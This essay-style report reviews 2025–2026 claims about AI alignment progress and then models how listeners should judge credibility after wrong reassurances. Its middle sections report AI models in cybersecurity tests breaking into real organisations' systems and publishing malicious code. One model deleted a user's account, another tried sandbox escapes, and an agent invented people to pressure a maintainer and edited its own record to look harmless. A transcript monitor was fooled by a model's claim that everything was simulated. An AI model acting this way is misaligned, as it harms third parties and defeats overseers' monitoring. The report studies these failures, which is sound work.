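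Also in January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. According to Transformer, Dalrymple was hopeful about using AI to oversee AI, particularly because current models had turned out more aligned than expected. Transformer points out that 5% is still one chance in twenty.

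Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gave a more mixed assessment in March. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which Barak presents as a set of intuitions, describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task, were still problems. Barak wanted researchers to look beyond single conversations to systems of vast numbers of agents. Barak thought the best news was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use them to monitor other models.

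In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but added that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder climbs. If a model takes half as many reckless actions per task as its predecessor, but people give it four times as many tasks to do unsupervised, they should expect twice as many reckless actions in total, and each may do more damage because the model is more capable. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In it, Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and conceded that this standard of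 rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

Critics objected to Anthropic calling its model "aligned". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Mythos* reproduces the exchange. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that Anthropic had seen signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions, trained the model until the signs disappeared, and called the result aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the model to the cleverest candidate in imperial China's civil service exam, who writes the best essays on Confucian ethics because he is best at predicting what the examiner wants. Yudkowsky suggested that Anthropic could truthfully have claimed "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks". Drake Thomas, who had drafted parts of the system card, replied that the card had been fairly open about how inadequate current methods would be for superintelligence,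 but he disagreed that present-day alignment was meaningless. Mowshowitz's view was closer to Soares's, though he thought Soares was too demanding.

Much of this dispute is about whether "aligned" describes a model's observed behaviour or its underlying goals. Anthropic had a lot of evidence that Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessors, although the best model in a series may still not be good enough. Nobody had the tools to check whether it had the right goals.

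### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the models had "hacked into three other organizations during testing". In August Anthropic found a fourth case, in records its first search had missed.

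All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised the company was real and attacked anyway, in four runs, and in one of them it deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, later worked out that the system was real, and stopped. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to give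 up, but the command to do so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a stranger's machine.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, which AISI had deliberately given internet access. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, and AISI says it cannot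 yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

Both Anthropic and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as testers commonly do to find out the most a model can do. Anthropic later calculated that the filters on one of its released models would have stopped its three main incidents.

### Anthropic's first account and its correction

On 30 July Anthropic judged that what had happened was "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test environment. Anthropic's reason was that it had told the models they were in a simulation, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated ones. It allowed that the distinction between the two kinds of failure was not sharp, and it thought Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally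 should have. It also took some encouragement from its most recent model, which had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

By 31 August Anthropic had partly changed its position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and also two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September Anthropic went further and said it now thought its models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

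Researchers had since run experiments on the records. They took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence that way in about 1% of cases. The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real had caused the attack, the second share should have fallen.

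A blunter intervention partly worked. When the researchers inserted a plain statement that the machine was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic also looked for evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was misleading anyone and found none. When it examined the model's internal activity, it found only weak hints of a mismatch with what the model wrote.

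The encouraging detail about the most recent model, that it had backed off during its run, held up less well. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off again within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic now says the good outcome may have been luck.

The July judgement was a mild and openly provisional overclaim. Anthropic published it six days after identifying the incidents, before it had done this analysis. Waiting for every experiment would have delayed the warning, but publishing that early meant Anthropic had to guess at causes or leave them out. Leaving them out would have been safer. Anthropic has since given METR, the outside evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation.

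### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". One possible reason is evaluation awareness, meaning the models may have behaved well only because they recognised the audits. This concern is serious because in April Anthropic found evidence in Mythos Preview's internal activity that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, the model was privately considering whether it was in a test.

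Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 29% of transcripts, the suite would measure a misbehavior rate of about 3.6%. The true rate would be 1.4 times that, a difference that matters but would not make a bad model look good. The error would be much larger if the model mainly suspected a test in the scenarios where it would otherwise behave worst. The 29% figure is an average, so it cannot rule that out.

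Leike had offered some evidence that models' awareness of being tested mattered less than people feared. Anthropic found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. If that awareness had been suppressing bad behaviour, the model should have looked worse afterwards, but it became less aware and less misaligned. The dataset may also have been harmful in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of awareness. It is still evidence against the idea that the progress of 2025 came mostly from models behaving well because they knew they were being tested.

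The other possible reason is that the audits never put a model in the kind of situation where it would fail. Anthropic had not tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its limits. It had also admitted in April that it struggled to imitate long working sessions in its audits, and the runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If such a situation occurs in one task in 10,000 and the model fails in 80% of those cases, the result is 8 failures per 100,000 tasks. An auditor who samples a thousand ordinary tasks would then have a 92% chance of seeing no such failure.

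These two explanations imply different results in a new test. If Mythos 5 had been behaving well whenever it recognised a test, it should have behaved well in the new one too. If nobody had tried the right scenario, the failure should appear once somebody did. Anthropic built a simulated version of the missing exercise, and over 150 runs Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. That favours the gap in coverage as the explanation, at least for this failure.

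A model's belief that it is in a simulation can make its behaviour worse, not only better as is usually assumed. In every run of the new test where a model did serious harm, it had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it met for bots or actors. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this belief, because many of its training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. It also acknowledges that its own replication is flawed, because the models that called the environment fake were right.

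Poor test coverage may also have affected which model Anthropic released. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with alignment exercises and one without. Some of the exercises were impossible tasks in which Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff found the version trained without the exercises much more usable. It scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was no larger than the ordinary variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. An audit that included impossible cybersecurity tasks might have shown a bigger difference between the two versions.

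A third reason is that nobody had read the records. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, the month of Leike's post and three months before the system card for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Opus 4.7 had written plainly in its reasoning that it had reached a real website with real users. The company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Better tests would not have helped, because the misbehaviour had already occurred during testing and was recorded in the company's files.

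### Evidence that the progress was real

Optimists can cite the rarity of the three incidents Anthropic announced in July, which came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate is limited reassurance, since few of those runs are likely to have combined an open route to the internet with a task the model could not solve. The company later screened roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four it knew about. No model in those four cases pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to conceal what it had done. This is close to what Garriga-Alonso would predict of models that are eager to do their job and a little naive. AISI's case fits less well, because an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

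Better evidence comes from a test created after the optimists made their claims. Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it had not been training models to score well on a measure of it. It then wrote 12 scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour, ran each one five times on every model, and had another model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most of its earlier models, going back to the Claude 4 series, averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4. Mythos 5 rose to about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. These results support the April claim that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model up to then.

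Anthropic chose scenarios in which Mythos 5 and other released models had already shown biased reasoning, which could make those models look worse than ones that played no part in the selection. In 2021, Bowman criticised researchers for a similar practice, quoting low scores on test sets made up of one system's mistakes. The gap between the older models and the newest is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the selection makes its exact size unreliable.

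Anthropic also has causal evidence. Its researchers took a checkpoint from halfway through the training of Mythos 5, where the average score was about 5.2, and continued training it with a wider range of alignment exercises. The resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This is roughly the comparison needed to support a claim about a training method, because both models started from the same checkpoint and the exercises did not specifically target the behaviour being measured. However, the test covers only one model, and Anthropic both developed the method and ran the test.

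The results of the simulated replications are more mixed. In the capture-the-flag scenario, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, far below the 82% for Mythos 5. But the rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%, so the newest models improved on Mythos 5 but did not improve on the older Opus models. A second scenario tested whether models would try to get out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, when they could not finish a task inside it. The rate fell from 56% for Opus 4.6 to 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications, but its chart for the sandbox test shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%). The company warns against using any of these numbers to rank models precisely, partly because the automated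 auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

The results suggest that average behaviour improved between 2025 and late 2026, but that one important release, Mythos 5, regressed and the standard tests could not distinguish the regression from noise. A developer who extrapolated from the good results of 2025 would have predicted the overall trend correctly but missed this exception.

### How each claim fared

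Hubinger's worries remain mostly untested, because none of Anthropic's incidents involved a model too clever for people to follow or one with lasting goals of its own. Hubinger's confidence about easily detected problems looks shakier. Opus 4.7 wrote out its reasoning in plain text, which made its misbehaviour very easy to detect, but it still reached a real company's data. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix the specific faults it found, so Hubinger may still be right. Hubinger also acknowledged that developers could fail to handle easily detected problems, and said this would be particularly embarrassing.

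Raising Dalrymple's estimate from 6.5% back to 45% would require multiplying the odds by about 12, so the summer's incidents would have to be about 12 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. That seems unlikely, since reckless shortcuts on impossible tasks could easily happen in either world. The incidents cannot settle an estimate like this, but a smaller increase would be reasonable.

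Barak's main claim, that alignment was improving too slowly for the stakes, seems to have held up well. The call to study systems of many agents seems to have held up even better, because an agent in AISI's tests left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used what it had left behind. But the good news about monitoring needs a qualification. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the event, over the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Nothing suggests that the two models were colluding, so a monitor can apparently fail just because it accepts the same bad argument as the model it monitors. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the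 behaviour reliably.

There is little evidence of how people understood these claims. The headline of Transformer's article denies that alignment is solved, which implies that some readers thought it was, and Soares objected to what "best-aligned" would make people picture. Most of the other claims are worded in a way that invites the broader reading listed here, but nobody has measured how many people read them that way.

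| Claim | Literal scope | Broader reading | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso, November 2025: alignment happens by default | Current training mostly yields models that follow their developers' intent, and will probably go on doing so | Further alignment research is unnecessary | Partly. Anthropic's models stuck to their assigned tasks, but Mythos 5 was worse without dedicated alignment training. The broader reading did not survive. |
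| Hubinger, November 2025: alignment remains hard | Current models are fairly well aligned, and the hard problems have not yet arrived | Developers have today's problems under control | The warning is still untested. The incidents weakened the broader reading. |
| Leike, January 2026: agentic misalignment at "essentially 0" | One family of tests, from Sonnet 4.5 onwards | Claude agents no longer take harmful actions on their own initiative | The incidents do not contradict the test result. The broader reading failed. |
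| Dalrymple, January 2026: extinction risk of 5–8% | One researcher's estimate, assuming no further progress on alignment | Misalignment is now a minor danger | Untested. The incidents justify a modest increase at most. |
| Barak, March 2026: alignment is improving, but too slowly | Intuitions about the trend, and about models monitoring one another | Alignment is keeping pace with capability | Yes on the trend, with a qualification about monitoring. Barak had rejected the broader reading. |
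| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview is the "best-aligned" model and the greatest alignment-related risk | A comparison with Anthropic's earlier models, on the company's own measures | The model has good goals and needs little supervision | A later test supports the comparison. Nothing supports the broader reading, which Anthropic's own warning contradicted. |
| Anthropic, July 2026: "closer to" an operational failure | A provisional judgement about three incidents | Claude's alignment was not at fault | No. Anthropic revised it in August and again in September. |

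## What should a listener infer when someone who reassured wrongly later warns?

How much a listener should discount a developer's warnings after a wrong reassurance depends on why the reassurance was wrong. Many people would discount them heavily, but in some cases the warnings should count for more.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. It tells a listener how to revise a belief after hearing something new, and it is simplest with odds. A 20% chance of danger means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When a speaker warns, the listener multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

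new odds = old odds × (how often the speaker warns when there is danger ÷ how often the speaker warns when there is none)

Someone who warns every day never misses a danger, but the ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing.

### Three kinds of speaker

In this invented example, the listener initially thinks there is a 0.2 chance of danger, and the speaker either warns or reassures. A calibrated speaker follows the evidence, which is good but imperfect. A biased speaker reassures unless the evidence of danger is overwhelming. A careless speaker hardly looks at the evidence.

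| Speaker | Warns when there is danger | Warns when there is none | Belief in danger after a warning | Belief in danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Biased towards reassurance | 40% | 2% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Careless | 50% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The calibrated speaker's ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8, which turns odds of 0.25 into odds of 2, or a probability of 0.67. The biased speaker, in the middle row, misses most dangers, yet this speaker's warning is surprisingly the most convincing of the three because it almost never comes when things are safe. But the biased speaker's reassurances are much weaker evidence. They lower the listener's belief in danger only from 0.2 to 0.13, while the calibrated speaker's lower it to 0.05.

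This result depends on how the bias works. The biased speaker in the table could have the same evidence as the calibrated one and hold back the weaker warnings. If the speaker instead suppressed half of all warnings at random, the rates would be 40% and 5%, the ratio would still be 8, and a warning would be no more convincing than a calibrated speaker's. So an optimist's warning deserves extra weight only if the optimist needed unusually strong evidence to give it.

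Political scientists have made a similar point about advisers. Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision-maker may have good reason to seek biased advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way a neutral adviser's cannot. The same reasoning might help a politician who acts out of character. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, identify conditions under which a governing party gains more support the less typical its policy is, as when hawks take steps towards peace.

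A biased adviser is not always the best one to have, because a policy-maker may ignore their objections. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert with a model of a policy-maker deciding whether to go ahead with a project. Suppose the project's effect is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10, and only the adviser knows it. The policy-maker likes the project and adds 2 to its effect. An adviser who dislikes it and subtracts 7 will object whenever the effect is below 7, which is 85% of the time. The average effect in those cases is −1.5, which the policy-maker values at +0.5, so the project goes ahead despite the objection.

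An enthusiast who rates the project 5 higher than its effect will object only when the effect is below −5, and the policy-maker then drops the project. But the enthusiast recommends going ahead when the effect is between −5 and −2, where the policy-maker would rather stop. The best adviser therefore has the same leaning as the policy-maker. That adviser raises the expected value of the decision from 2 to 3.6, while the enthusiast raises it to about 3.4. A company that relies on an optimist for warnings can trust the ones it gets, but it will miss others it would have wanted.

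Bias also limits how precise a speaker can credibly be. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check. Sobel and Crawford (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased speaker relying on cheap talk can do no better than report a broad range in which the truth lies, and that the listener can learn more when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Wolitzky (2024) gives a simple version in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for an MIT course. In a version adapted to danger, the level of danger might lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the speaker might want the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too low.

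If the listener believed exact figures, the speaker would take 0.1 off each one. The listener would expect that and add it back, so the speaker would take off more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Two messages can still be informative, "low" for any danger up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above it. The listener then estimates 0.35 or 0.85. At a true level of 0.7, the speaker would like an estimate of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so the speaker gains nothing by switching messages. A bias of 0.02 would allow up to five informative levels, while with a bias of 0.25 or more, no message would be informative. As in the table, the warning is more specific than the reassurance.

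### After one false reassurance

Listeners rarely know which kind of speaker they are hearing. If a listener thinks all three kinds are equally likely, a warning raises the probability they assign to danger from 0.2 to about 0.45.

Now the speaker reassures, and the danger turns out to be real. A calibrated speaker makes this mistake in 20% of dangerous cases, a biased one in 60% and a careless one in 50%. The listener divides each figure by their sum, 130%, and the probabilities of the three kinds become about 0.15, 0.46 and 0.38. The listener now has good reason to doubt that the speaker is calibrated. But most of the probability lost by the calibrated kind has gone to the biased kind, whose warnings are the strongest evidence of danger, and this largely offsets the gain for the careless kind. When the same speaker later warns, the listener's belief in the danger rises to about 0.41, only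 slightly less than it would have without the false reassurance.

Other assumptions produce a much larger fall:

| What the listener assumes or learns | Belief after a warning, before the error came out | Belief after a warning, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is calibrated, biased or careless | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Speaker is calibrated or careless, never biased | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| As above, and a calibrated speaker misses only 1% of dangers | 0.43 | 0.24 |
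| All three kinds are possible, and the reassurance turns out to have had no tests behind it | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| All three kinds are possible, and the error was a false alarm | 0.45 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the listener can explain the error only by bad luck or carelessness. In the third, the listener can nearly rule out bad luck too, because a calibrated speaker would almost never miss a danger. The third row might describe people who think competent experts don't make such mistakes, and they should react most strongly to a single failure.

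The fourth row separates overclaims from honest errors, on the assumption that careless speakers skip the tests 60% of the time and other speakers 10%. A listener learns little about a speaker's carelessness from a false reassurance alone, but considerably more from finding out that there was never any evidence for it. This is one reason to expect an exposed overclaim to damage the credibility of later warnings more than an honest forecast that turned out wrong.

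In this example, a false alarm also reduces the effect of the speaker's next warning about four times as much as a false reassurance does. Biased speakers hardly ever raise false alarms and calibrated ones seldom do, so a false alarm is strong evidence that the speaker is careless. Experiments would have to test whether real listeners reason this way. If they do, exaggerating danger would weaken a person's later warnings more than exaggerating progress would.

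The example even implies that repeated false reassurances can make a warning stronger. A warning raises belief to 0.40 after two false reassurances but to 0.59 after ten, because the listener is by then fairly sure that the speaker is biased rather than careless. This result is a good reason not to take the example too literally, since few people would listen to anyone for that long, and a speaker with ten exposed errors might well start to behave differently.

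The calculation also leaves out that a listener who learns a danger was real when experts had denied it may reasonably conclude that such dangers are more common than they had thought. If the listener's starting estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.23, a later warning raises it to about 0.46, slightly higher than the same warning would have raised it before the error came out. The warning multiplies the odds by less because the speaker has lost credibility, but the listener ends up at least as worried.

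### Speakers who gain either way

A listener can fairly easily correct for a speaker with a known leaning, but it is harder when the speaker gains from both reassurance and alarm. An AI company may profit from reassurance when it is selling a model, and from alarm when it wants people to think the model is powerful or wants rules that would burden its rivals. If it says whatever is most profitable that week, it warns equally often whether or not there is danger. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener should stay at 0.2 after either message. Critics who call AI companies' warnings marketing seem to have something like this in mind.

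Having both motives makes a speaker's statements worthless only if those motives alone determine what the speaker says. Suppose the company follows its interests 70% of the time, warning in half of those cases, and otherwise behaves like the calibrated speaker. A warning then raises the listener's belief from 0.2 to 0.28, which makes it weak evidence, about as good as a warning from someone who has just been caught reassuring without tests.

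Even a wholly self-interested speaker can sometimes convey information. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller profits equally from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, though praising both would be useless. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. By analogy, a company that gains equally from alarm about two dangers could credibly say which is worse, even if nobody should believe its claims about how bad they are. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because a slight preference for one message could decide what the speaker says.

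### Building a reputation and spending it

So far each speaker has behaved in a fixed way. Real speakers know that people will remember what they say, so they have a reason to be accurate now if they want to be believed later. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives. The speaker becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and sometimes gains by exploiting that credibility.

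A clean record may be less informative than it looks. In an example from Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987), a board can hire either a dull, safe candidate or a more effective one who may secretly want a policy the board dislikes. The board thinks there is a one-third chance that the effective candidate shares its aims. It would choose the safe candidate for a single term, but over five terms it hires the effective one for at least the first four, because even a candidate who secretly opposes the board's preferred policy will follow it for the first three. That candidate might abandon it in the fourth term and certainly will in the fifth.

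The board learns nothing during those three good terms, because both kinds of candidate behave identically. Its estimate stays at one-third until the fourth term, when a hostile candidate would defect half the time, so good conduct raises the estimate to a half. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study sources of secret intelligence, describe a general pattern in which early trust-building typically comes before exploitation. A developer's run of accurate reports on small matters is therefore limited evidence about what it will say when much more money is at stake.

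The example assumes that the board can recognise a defection, but a wrong reassurance about a complicated AI system could be a lie or a mistake. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose own information is unreliable. In their model, an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. The same uncertainty keeps honest speakers from losing all credibility after one error.

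In both of these models, a bad speaker wants the opposite of what the listener wants. If a listener were certain of that, a warning could even be reassuring. Suppose someone raises alarms mainly to distract from real dangers, and so warns in 15% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. A warning from that person should lower a listener's estimated probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.11. In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) show a similar effect in politics, where even perfectly rational voters can think more highly of a candidate they already favor after hearing something bad about them.

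Reputation can also make an honest speaker lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants what the listener wants, but the listener suspects the adviser of always pushing in one direction. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that an AI researcher is an alarmist, and the researcher's private evidence is right 75% of the time. An honest researcher reports what the evidence shows, while an alarmist warns whenever it points to danger and half the time when it points to safety.

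Under Morris's formulas, a warning that proves correct lowers the listener's trust in the researcher's honesty from 0.50 to 0.46, because alarmists, who warn more often, also give more correct warnings. A warning that proves wrong lowers it to 0.29. A reassurance raises it to 0.67, even if it proves wrong. An honest researcher who wants people to listen next year therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a danger now. If listeners worry more about industry boosters, the incentive reverses, and accurate good news lowers trust in the speaker.

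Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser's statements carry no information. This happens only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so an honest adviser with evidence of an imminent catastrophe has much less reason to hold back. The problem also shrinks if the adviser can prove what evidence they had. Morris's result applies to expert judgement that outsiders can't check, which includes many statements about whether a model is aligned.

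The earlier argument about optimists is weaker once an optimist's mistake has come out, because people then suspect a bias towards reassurance, and warning becomes a way for the optimist to repair their reputation. Suppose the biased speaker now warns in 60% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones, instead of 40% and 2%. A warning then raises the listener's belief that there is danger to 0.43, not 0.83. A warning that goes against the speaker's known leaning is strong evidence only if the speaker loses something by giving it, or at least gains nothing.

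Listeners still gain something by remembering past errors. Morris points out that this can discourage biased speakers from distorting their advice and helps listeners work out whom to trust. But it can also push honest speakers into saying the safe thing, and which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

### Damage to a whole field

The person who warns is often not the person who reassured. A company may announce progress, and an unconnected academic may later warn of a danger. If the listener can tell them apart and sees no link between them, the company's mistake shouldn't change how much the listener trusts the academic. An academic who warned while the company was reassuring should gain credibility. In the example with three kinds of speaker, being right about one danger raises the effect of that person's next warning from 0.45 to 0.48. For a listener who thinks of the company and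 the academic as "AI experts", and remembers only that the experts were wrong, the effect of the academic's warning would fall to 0.41.

A whole field can lose credibility in two ways. First, people may forget who said what. If a listener knows that one of ten developers gave a false reassurance but not which one, each has a one-in-ten chance of being responsible, and a warning from any of them raises belief to about 0.446 instead of 0.450. This spreads the damage across all ten developers but adds little to the total. Second, people may think the developers are alike, perhaps because they use the same tests and face the same commercial pressures. If the listener is sure that all ten are of the same kind, then after one developer's error a warning from any of them raises belief only to 0.41, so the total damage is ten times as large. That inference is sometimes fair, for example when the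 false reassurance came from a test that every developer uses, because the test's failure is evidence about all of them.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains why groups have trouble protecting a shared reputation. When outsiders can observe only some of a member's past conduct, they judge that member partly by the conduct they can see and partly by what they know of the group. They would have no need to consider the group if they could observe all of each member's past conduct, and members would have no reason to behave well for the sake of the group's name if outsiders could observe none of it.

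Tirole's main example is corruption, where a temporary lapse can do permanent damage. Suppose that for one period everyone has an unusually strong temptation to cheat. Those who cheat then have bad records, which give them less reason to be honest afterwards. Newcomers have clean records, but outsiders don't trust them because they can't reliably tell them from the older cheats. If the suspicion lasts long enough, the newcomers have too little to gain from honesty, so they cheat too, and the next generation inherits the same suspicion. A short crackdown doesn't undo this, although a long enough period without corruption can. Tirole doesn't present this as a general law.

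Applied to AI, the model would predict lasting harm only if new researchers and companies came to see careful claims as pointless because nobody would believe them. People in the field can make that less likely by recording who claimed what, on what evidence, and how it turned out, so that outsiders can judge a careful newcomer separately from the rest.

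## What do experiments show about trust after wrong reassurance and false alarms?

In theory, learning that a speaker's reassurance was false can weaken that speaker's later warnings a little or a lot, depending on what listeners think caused the error. An ideal experiment would have a speaker reassure people, let them find out that the danger was real, and then measure their response to the same speaker's next warning. Psychologists and weather researchers have tested parts of that sequence. Their studies involve courtroom witnesses, advisers in a guessing game, automated alarms and weather forecasters, so applying the results to AI developers takes some guesswork.

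### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked whether a mistake hurts a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions got the time of a thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half. Readers found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. An unsure prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a certain one who didn't.

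The sample was small, with about 12 readers per version, but the result held up in the second experiment, in which 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. People believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about their own activities earlier that day. Then they believed the hesitant one. Although the mistake had nothing to do with the accident, people apparently took it as evidence about how far to trust the witness's confidence in general. If they treat AI developers the same way, a company that was too sure about one model's honesty could lose credibility on quite different subjects.

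MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this up in 2008 with two more experiments on opposing witnesses. Whom people believed depended on whether the witnesses had been justified in believing what they said, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the results. This is close to the difference between an overclaim and an honest error, and it suggests that ordinary listeners can tell the two apart when shown the relevant evidence. The skill may be fairly sophisticated, because in the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

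The people who read about these witnesses had nothing to lose by trusting the wrong one, but *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) offered prizes for accuracy. The 184 participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by choosing among ten-pound bands. After each guess, they saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The adviser was either about 95% confident or about 30% confident. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

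Afterwards they rated the adviser's credibility. Among advisers who had been wrong, the confident ones scored 2.23 out of 5 and the hesitant ones 2.84. If the groups were of equal size, that gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. A rational listener would also treat the two differently, because if their confidence were well calibrated, an adviser who was 95% sure each time would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million attempts, and one who was 30% sure about once in six. But accuracy mattered more than confidence. Advisers who had been right scored 1.31 points higher on average than those who had been wrong.

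Sah and colleagues also measured influence, by how far participants moved from their own guess towards the adviser's. They moved 84% of the way when the adviser had a good record and 54% when the record was bad. On this measure, participants did not penalise confident advisers significantly more than hesitant ones for having been wrong. Sah and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the influence measure may be less reliable and that people may not notice what sways them. It was also sensible to give the adviser some weight, because participants knew that the adviser had seen a full-length picture. Whatever the explanation, a survey showing that people trusted a developer less after an overclaim wouldn't establish that they had stopped acting on what it said.

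### When listeners cannot easily check

Those participants found out immediately whether the adviser was right. In a second experiment with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave this feedback free to one group and withheld it from another. A third group could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket. The ratings from the first two groups show how much an adviser gained or lost when people learned the adviser's record:

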